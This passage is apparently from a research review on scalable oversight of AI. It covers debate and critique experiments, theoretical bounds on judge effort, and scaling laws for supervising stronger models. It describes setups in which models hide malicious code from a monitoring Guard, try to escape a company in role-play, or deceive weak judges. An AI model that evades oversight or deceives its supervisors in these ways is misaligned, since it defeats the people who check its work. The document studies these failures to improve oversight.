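In the other two pairings, debate did not help. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked less when they could rely on a critic's opinion. In one pairing, the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% in debate. Human judges might do the same, and the time saved would then come from checking less.

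If one critique worked as well for people as it did for these models, an experimenter could drop the later rounds. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the opening statements made up a little over a third of the experts' text. But a quarter of the judges' mistakes in that study came from stopping after one round. The judges could not see the story, and one debater was always defending a wrong answer, so an opening statement was harder to trust than a critique of a visible answer. Which setting is closer to real oversight depends on whether people can see what they are judging.

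More rounds may also matter during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debates to train a model with feedback from another model. Adding a rebuttal to the answer and critique partly made up for a deliberately weakened judge, and accuracy was almost the same as with the standard judge and no rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured verdicts without training on them, so both results can be true.

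### How little of a debate a judge could inspect

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate a judge has to look at if both debaters play perfectly. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does. The judge can pick these bits from the question or the transcript.

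Their result relies on cross-examination. Suppose Alice adds up 1,000 numbers and writes down every running total. If her final figure is wrong, at least one addition must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong addition if there is one, and the judge checks only that addition.

The same trick works for any computation made of s simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one. Reading Bob's pointer takes log₂(s) bits, because each bit halves the number of places he could mean. The judge then reads three more bits, the result Alice claims for the step and its two inputs:

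bits inspected ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. Alice can also write out the reasoning the judge would have used to decide a longer debate, so the judge has to check only one step of that reasoning too.

The main theorem shows that, for every problem debate can settle with a judge who has limited computing power, the number of bits the judge inspects grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. Doubling the length therefore adds a small fixed number of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a question a million bits long, which would need about 20. That is the minimum when the answer depends on every part of the question, and the theorem allows a multiple of it. If the judge's own reasoning would have taken a million squared steps, the formula gives about 43.

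The number of checks a judge makes does not determine how many minutes they take, because some checks take much longer than others. Checking one bit of a logical computation takes a moment. In a debate about a contract, the disputed step might be whether one clause contradicts another, and the judge could have to read ten pages to answer yes or no. Twenty checks take 20 seconds at one second each, but more than three hours at ten minutes each.

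The theory also assumes that debaters have unlimited ability. In practice, Bob may miss Alice's mistake, and the judge would then approve a wrong answer after a very quick check. The theory also assumes that the judge never errs. If people misjudge a single step one time in ten and the verdict depends on that step, up to one verdict in ten is wrong. A majority vote of three independent judges on the step would reduce that to about 3% but triple the human time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few checks as the theory predicts.

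*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a measure closer to human cost, the number of yes-or-no questions put to human judgment. It treats human judgment as an *oracle* that the debaters and the judge can question, and looks for debates that need as few questions as possible. An experimenter could time people on such questions and multiply the time per question by the number the theory requires. The result would be a lower limit, because people also need time to understand what the debate is about before they can answer.

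### What to report

The template below covers what a reader needs to compare a method with the alternatives. The example is an invented study of AI debate in which half of the answers are wrong.

| Item | What to give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge time | Average minutes used, the time budget and the number of judges per verdict | 8 minutes used of 15, one judge |
| Other human time per verdict | Debaters, adjudicators, catch trials and discarded work | 2 minutes, with no human debaters |
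| One-off human time | Total hours, what they covered and the number of verdicts they served | 120 hours of prompts, screening and training for 1,000 verdicts, or 7.2 minutes each |
| Computing | Cost per verdict and number of model calls | $0.40, six calls |
| Amount of argument | Rounds and words the judge received | 2 rounds, 600 words |
| Errors | False-accept and false-reject rates with their margins of error, and the share of wrong answers | 32% and 20%, each ± 4 points, half wrong |
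| Same hours without the method | Every alternative tested, with its time and accuracy | One unaided judge, 10 minutes, 60% |
| Full access to the source | Time and accuracy of an unhurried judge who reads everything | 30 minutes, 90% |
| Who judged | Number of judges, how the researchers chose them and the order of conditions | 60 people, the same for every method, in random order |

The time allowed without the method should equal the sum of the first two rows, which is 10 minutes here. The alternatives should also get as much preparation as the method. If the researchers spend weeks improving the debate prompts but give the unaided judges no practice, the method may win only because of the preparation. The row for full access matters most in hidden-information studies, because without it readers cannot tell how much the restriction hurt performance.

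### The cost-accuracy frontier

Comparing methods at a single budget, such as 10 or 70 minutes, doesn't show how they compare at other budgets. After testing several methods, an experimenter can plot each one's accuracy against its human time per verdict. The *cost-accuracy frontier* consists of the methods that no other method beats on both accuracy and time. These figures are invented, and the sources differ only in reading time.

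| Method | Accuracy | Minutes per verdict, short story | Minutes per verdict, source that takes ten hours to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI critique and a judge | 72% | 6 | 6 |
| One unaided judge | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| AI debate and a judge | 74% | 10 | 10 |
| Seven unaided judges voting | 63% | 70 | 70 |
| Two human debaters and a judge | 80% | 70 | 70 |
| One judge who reads everything | 90% | 30 | 610 |

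With the short story, the frontier consists of the AI critique, the AI debate and the judge who reads everything. Human debate takes more than twice as long as reading and is less accurate. With the longer source, human debate joins the frontier, provided the debaters already know the material. If they had to read it first, they would add 20 hours of human time, and reading would again be both cheaper and more accurate. Unaided judges are off the frontier in both cases. (They would probably do worse with the longer source than the table assumes.)

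Supervisors can also mix methods. If they send a random sixth of the answers about the short story to a judge who reads everything, and have the rest judged with one AI critique each, verdicts take 10 minutes on average and are 75% accurate. That is one percentage point more accurate than AI debate for the same time, so AI debate drops off the frontier once mixing is allowed. With the longer source, AI debate stays on the frontier, because reading everything takes so long that a mixture can't reach 74% in 10 minutes.

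A frontier drawn from small samples will tend to include methods that scored well by chance. If each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 5 points, the difference between 72% for critique and 74% for debate could be due to chance, and the method that takes less human time is the sensible choice until a larger study finds a difference. Plotting the false-accept rate instead of accuracy may also change which methods are on the frontier.

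## From minutes of judging to large gaps in ability

The cost-accuracy frontier shows which methods did best with the judges and tasks in one experiment. Researchers usually care about a harder case, in which people supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves. They hope a method that helps someone judge in five minutes a question that would normally take half an hour will also help someone judge work they could not check in any amount of time.

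That hope rests on three assumptions:

- Hurried judges and outmatched judges make the same kinds of error. A method that catches the slips of people who skim may do nothing for people who read every word and misunderstand it.
- Results change smoothly with the *capability gap*, which is how much better the AI is at the task than the judge. Otherwise, researchers can learn little about a large gap by studying a small one.
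- The help still works when the judge cannot check it. Quotations helped people judge questions about stories partly because the judge or a program could confirm that the words were there.

### How rushed the judges were

Bowman and colleagues estimated that a QuALITY story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so we can calculate how short of time the judges were.

AI systems now complete tasks that take people much longer than reading a story. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of these tasks with the *50% time horizon*. METR times skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to predict how often an AI succeeds on tasks of each length. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The longest horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is at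 least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model added in May 2026.

A supervisor only has to check the work, not redo it. The experts in OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark took about 27% as long to review a deliverable as to produce one. At that rate, a 16-hour task would take about 4.3 hours to review.

| What the judge has to check | Time needed | Time allowed | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
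| Story, QuALITY's hurried readers | 15 to 30 minutes | 45 seconds | 20- to 40-fold |
| Story, Parrish's single-turn study | 15 to 30 minutes | 90 seconds | 10- to 20-fold |
| Story, Bowman's participants | 15 to 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 3- to 6-fold |
| AI's work on a 16-hour task | about 4.3 hours | 5 minutes | about 50-fold |
| AI's work on a 16-hour task | about 4.3 hours | 43 to 86 minutes | 3- to 6-fold |

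An experimenter would have to give a reviewer of the 16-hour task about an hour per judgment to create the same time pressure that Bowman's participants faced.

The horizon figures are rough. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and when it announced the current set of tasks, it acknowledged that the set contained relatively few that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure, so 16 hours may now be too low.

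The figure could also be too high for ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by software, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If the right figure were two hours, a review would take about 32 minutes, six or seven times as long as a judge with five minutes has. A five-minute study would then be close to real conditions, at least in terms of time.

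### Why more minutes may not help

Two tasks can be equally short of time but differ in how much extra people would help. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each, and it treats a search through a huge text the same way. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Finding the decisive passage in a story is mostly a search, so six readers could each take a sixth of the text. Extra people would help much less if a reviewer had to follow one long chain of reasoning.

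Lack of knowledge is a separate problem. A shortage of time leaves the judge at an early point on the accuracy-time curve, while a missing concept can lower the maximum accuracy the judge can reach. Suppose specialists and laypeople judge the same answers under three time budgets. The figures are invented.

| Time budget | Specialists | Laypeople, if time makes up for knowledge | Laypeople, if it does not |
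|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| 20 minutes | 84% | 70% | 61% |
| 60 minutes | 90% | 84% | 62% |

In the middle case, laypeople match specialists when they have three or four times as long. An experimenter could then use specialists with five minutes to stand in for laypeople with twenty. In the last case, laypeople never reach the specialists' five-minute score, so no ratio of minutes can represent the gap.

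Which case applies probably depends on what the judge is missing. A few extra minutes are enough to look up a definition, but not to learn the mathematics behind an unfamiliar proof.

### Answering what you know and deferring otherwise

The results of Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that people can make up for a lack of knowledge by questioning an AI. But the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues raised the possibility that participants had just answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest.

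On the exam questions, participants averaged 4.5 turns of conversation when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication by the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. These results are no evidence that long cross-examination made people accurate.

By a rough calculation, the simple strategy would have given participants an accuracy of about 76%, close to the 75.4% they scored with the model's help. Unaided, they scored 57.2% on the exam questions, which had four options. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they must have known about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. Answering the 43% themselves and accepting the model's answer on the remaining 57% would therefore have given them 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%.

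The match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people always recognize when they know the answer, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they can't answer as on the rest. But it shows that the whole gain could have come without anyone spotting a mistake in the model's reasoning.

For the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, but participants scored 76.8%. Some of the difference may come from participants checking the assistant's claims against the story. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and conversation length on this task.

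People who rely on their own knowledge catch an AI's mistake only if they already know the right answer. In the calculation, they correct about 18 of the model's 43 mistakes per hundred questions. If a better model makes only five mistakes per hundred, all on questions that specialists find hard, a layperson may know none of the answers and accept all five. The false-accept rate would then rise from about 58% to 100%, even though the model is much more accurate.

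### Seven minutes of questioning

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to make laypeople's existing knowledge useless by asking about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. (The paper names GPT-4 when it introduces this experiment, but its method section describes the older GPT-3.5.)

Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants first gave a probability for each option, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, without using the web, and gave a final probability. Half of them read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Everyone knew that the model was usually but not always right. The median time was about seven minutes per question.

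Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but someone who had always taken the model's original answer would have scored 75%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

The published figures account for the four-point drop. The model was wrong on 192 of the questions and right on 576. Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192, so to reach 71% overall, they must have been right on about 473 of the 576. Their questioning therefore corrected 72 mistakes and turned about 103 right answers into wrong ones.

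Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer this time without clearly contradicting itself, so the participant only had to believe it. In 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, had worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. This second group showed skill at checking, but that skill depends on the model contradicting itself. A more capable system that was consistently wrong, or that was trying to deceive, would contradict itself less.

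Participants who read arguments for both options did better when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant overall benefit.

### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time and a source of evidence other than the AI. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well enough on a shorter version of the task. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of web research, with chatbots forbidden. GPT-4's answers and reasoning were right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also saw six questions that GPT-4 had suggested researching to test its answer.

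| | Conversation experiment | Research experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and questions | 192 people, 4 questions each | 106 people, 48 questions each |
| Time per question | about 7 minutes | about 20 minutes |
| Accuracy of always believing the AI | 75% | 75% |
| Judges with the AI's help | 69% | 74% |
| Judges with the AI's help and the extra material | 73% | 73% |
| People without the AI | 55% | 73% (only 10 people) |

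The freelancers did roughly 1,700 hours of research and earned about $89,000 in total, at $17.50 a question, not counting bonuses. They were no more accurate than someone who always believed GPT-4.

The ten people who researched the questions without an AI answer did as well as those who saw one first. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. With only ten people, the 73% is uncertain, but it suggests that people learned something from the time and web access. For example, one Lojban question asked for the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed in a single word, and anyone could look up both words and find that one means to weep and the other to cry out.

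The AI's answer also affected how people interpreted what they found. On average, participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one the judge confirms makes the answer look better, even if none of them settles the question. Model judges made a similar mistake in the look-up experiment, crediting debaters for true but irrelevant claims.

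Some of this deference was sensible, because participants had been told, correctly, that the AI was usually right. But research made people surer of wrong answers, which suggests that longer time budgets may not solve the problem. An accuracy-time curve drawn only from the AI's wrong answers could slope downwards.

The bias may arise even if the judge never sees an answer because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, evaluators can often guess what a powerful AI would claim. A person who has watched a system succeed at everything else may start out inclined to say that it can be trusted. Experiments that assign an AI the wrong side half the time do not test this, because their judges have no reason to expect it to be right.

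The experiments used models from 2023, two-option questions and simple kinds of help. Experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested research questions likely to be useful, so better suggestions might have worked. It can be hard to do better than simply trusting an AI that is usually right, and spending three times as many minutes was not enough in these experiments.

### Making the judge weaker by degrees

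Researchers who want to vary the capability gap mostly use models as judges, because they can choose from many models of different strengths. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues had copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a strong Google model from 2024, debate in front of four judges. The results for three of them, on text tasks where judge and debaters had the same information, came up earlier. Setting them beside the fourth, Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, shows that debate helped only in the middle of the range:

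| Judge | Strength compared with the debaters | Effect of debate, compared with answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | the same | less accurate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | weaker | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| GPT-3.5 | weaker | slightly more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemma 7B | much weaker | less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to benefit much from the debates, while the debaters, as copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, had no information that it lacked as a judge. If so, debate helps only when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Someone who had tested only the two middle judges would have expected debate to give a weaker judge little or no benefit, and would have missed the harm.

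They also let the AI choose which answer to defend. With a single adviser, judges tended to accept its choice whether or not it was right. When a second AI argued the other side, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Recchia and colleagues found something similar when people read arguments for both options, except that those people did not become worse at accepting right answers.

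Changing the debaters instead of the judge gave mildly encouraging results. With Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, stronger debaters led to somewhat higher accuracy when the judge could not see the source article. They made little difference when the judge and debaters had the same information, which is closer to the situation of a supervisor who can see an AI's work but can't follow it.

### A formula for the gap

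Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find a formula for how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They treated supervision as a game between a Guard, who supervises, and a Houdini, who tries to evade supervision. They used fourteen models as players in four games. In a debate, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were Houdinis. In another game, the Houdini hid a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspected the code. The other two were the party game Mafia and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

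Each model received a separate rating for each role, on the scale that chess players use. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

They then related each rating to the model's general ability, g, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena. The formula has three parts:

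- below some level g₁, rating = E₁
- between g₁ and g₂, rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)
- above g₂, rating = E₂

Below g₁, the model is too weak to play the game, so small improvements in ability don't raise its rating. Above g₂, it plays as well as anyone can. Between the two, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the rating. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in a simple counting game. For the four oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to choose among the full formula and simpler versions without one or both of the flat parts.

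In the debate game, the judge's rating rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. In the code game, the Houdini's rating rose more with general ability than the Guard's did. But stronger models were no better at hiding their malicious functions, only more likely to write ones that worked, so the slope of the Houdini's rating partly measured programming skill rather than skill at deception.

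The paper's headline estimates are for a gap of 400 points, at which the Guard would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. A debate judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so the 51.7% is not evidence that debate works at this gap.

These estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that no rating levels off. The models' scores ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two players were 400 points apart. A bend above the strongest model tested may not be detectable in these data, just as the ceiling of an accuracy-time curve cannot be found in a study with short time budgets. Suppose the fitted ratings of the Guard and Houdini rise together, point for point, so that players of equal general ability each win half the time. If the Guard's rating actually stopped rising at a general ability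 of 1500, a Guard would win only 9% of games when both players had a general ability of 1900, but the fitted lines would still predict 50%.

The debate results have further weaknesses. Each data set contributed only 20 questions, and the players were models instructed to deceive, which may not resemble models that learned to deceive in training. Recchia and colleagues add that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so stronger judges may have known the answers without needing the debate. In real oversight, people will give stronger systems harder work.

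### Supervising in small steps

Engels and colleagues also studied a way to avoid large gaps. A trusted overseer supervises a slightly stronger system, which then supervises the next, and so on. If this worked, people would directly supervise only the first system, and the relevant experiments would be those with small gaps.

The chain fails if any step fails, so each added step is another way for it to fail. Suppose the strongest system is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, and ratings rise point for point with ability. Under the formula, direct supervision succeeds 15% of the time, a two-step chain 18%, and a three-step chain 16%. In games that favour the Guard more strongly, extra steps help much more.

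The formula multiplies the chances of success at each step, which assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be. For example, if the first system learned to hide a certain kind of error from people, it might also fail to report that error in the system it supervises.

### What model judges can show about people

Model judges are useful for identifying fragile designs. An experimenter can test the same debates on ten judges of different strengths, see where the benefit disappears, and then spend the budget for human judges on the interesting part of that range. Experiments with models can also show that a method fails for a general reason, such as the critic being no better than the judge at spotting errors.

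Experiments that use models as judges cannot show how many minutes a person would need, how well a person's attention would hold up over a day of reviewing, or what effect a bonus would have. A model may also have been trained on a lot of legal text and still fail at a step of reasoning that a careful layperson would manage.

There is also a statistical problem, because running one model a thousand times shows how that model judges but not how much judges differ. People differ a lot, as the range from 50% to 90% among the ten unaided researchers suggests. Fourteen models count as fourteen judges at most, and in effect fewer if several come from the same company or learned from similar data.

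An experimenter can check the substitution by giving people and models the same answers to judge and comparing which wrong answers they accept. Comparing accuracy alone is not enough, because two judges can both be right 75% of the time and share hardly any mistakes.

### The case for a cheap test

Timed experiments can rule out bad methods with few resources. An experimenter can recruit ordinary readers, change one thing at a time and score verdicts against answers that careful people agree on. If a method makes hurried judges approve more wrong answers on questions they could understand, there is little reason to expect it to protect judges who understand less. Wen and colleagues found that false accepts rose after approval-based training when judges had three- and ten-minute limits, and it would be surprising if weaker judges had done better.

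In some jobs, people are short of time, just as they are in a timed experiment. A qualified code reviewer with a long queue can understand the code but has little time to check it, so results from hurried programmers apply fairly directly.

Rejecting a method on this basis can still be a mistake. Debate did not help Parrish's hurried judges, who could search the story themselves, but it did help Khan's judges, who could not see the story. A failure is therefore a good reason to reject a method only if its cause would also apply to the harder case.

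Success in these experiments is weaker evidence than failure, because experimenters can only score judges on errors that careful readers, specialists or an answer key could identify. With a far more capable system, the errors that would matter most are those that none of these could identify, so no experiment with gold labels can include them. If the system learns from human approval, training would also tend to preserve those errors, since nobody would mark them down.

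### Designs that make extrapolation safer

An experimenter cannot remove this problem, but can test the assumptions behind the extrapolation instead of taking them for granted.

One way to test whether a time limit imitates a lack of knowledge is to give the same answers to hurried specialists and to laypeople with plenty of time. If the two groups accept the same wrong answers, the imitation is reasonable for that task. Bowman and colleagues could not make this comparison because they used reading questions for one handicap and exam questions for the other. This test would also show whether extra minutes bring laypeople up to the specialists' level, as in the middle column of the invented table, or whether laypeople level off below it.

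Varying the ability gap and the time budget together shows whether the results change smoothly. Three gaps, three budgets and two oversight methods make 18 combinations. With budgets of 2, 8 and 30 minutes and the 1,380 verdicts per group from the earlier sample-size example, judging would take about 5,500 hours. Collecting 300 verdicts per combination and fitting one model to all of them would take about 1,200 hours, but would require more assumptions about the shape of the results. The questions should get harder as the AI gets stronger. Otherwise judges may do well because they already know the answers, and the experimenter may mistake this for an ability to supervise.

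Predicting a result before collecting it also helps. Suppose false-accept rates are 20%, 27% and 34% at three increasing gaps. Before testing a fourth, equally spaced gap, the experimenter writes down that its rate will be between 33% and 49%. A result of 43% gives some support for extrapolating one more step. A result of 60% shows that the trend broke after a single step, so it would be unwise to rely on it over ten. Fitting a curve afterwards gives much weaker evidence, because it is nearly always possible to find one that passes through four points.

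Every such experiment should report the score a judge would get by always believing the AI, as Recchia and colleagues recommend, along with accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong. They also suggest testing whether extra time helps or hurts judges who start with the wrong belief. To create that situation, the experimenter can show judges the AI's preferred answer before offering any help.

The tasks also need to be longer. Experts could review work that takes a professional a full day, with time limits of 10, 30 and 110 minutes, while a panel without a time limit sets the gold labels. With 100 deliverables and a different expert for each time limit, the timed reviews would take 250 hours. If three experts each spent 109 minutes on every deliverable, as in *GDPval*, the gold labels would take another 545 hours. At that benchmark's wage of about $47 an hour, the study would cost roughly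 $37,000, before recruitment and the cost of producing the deliverables. If half of the deliverables were wrong, each false-accept rate would be based on 50 verdicts, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from 50%, but not from 30%.
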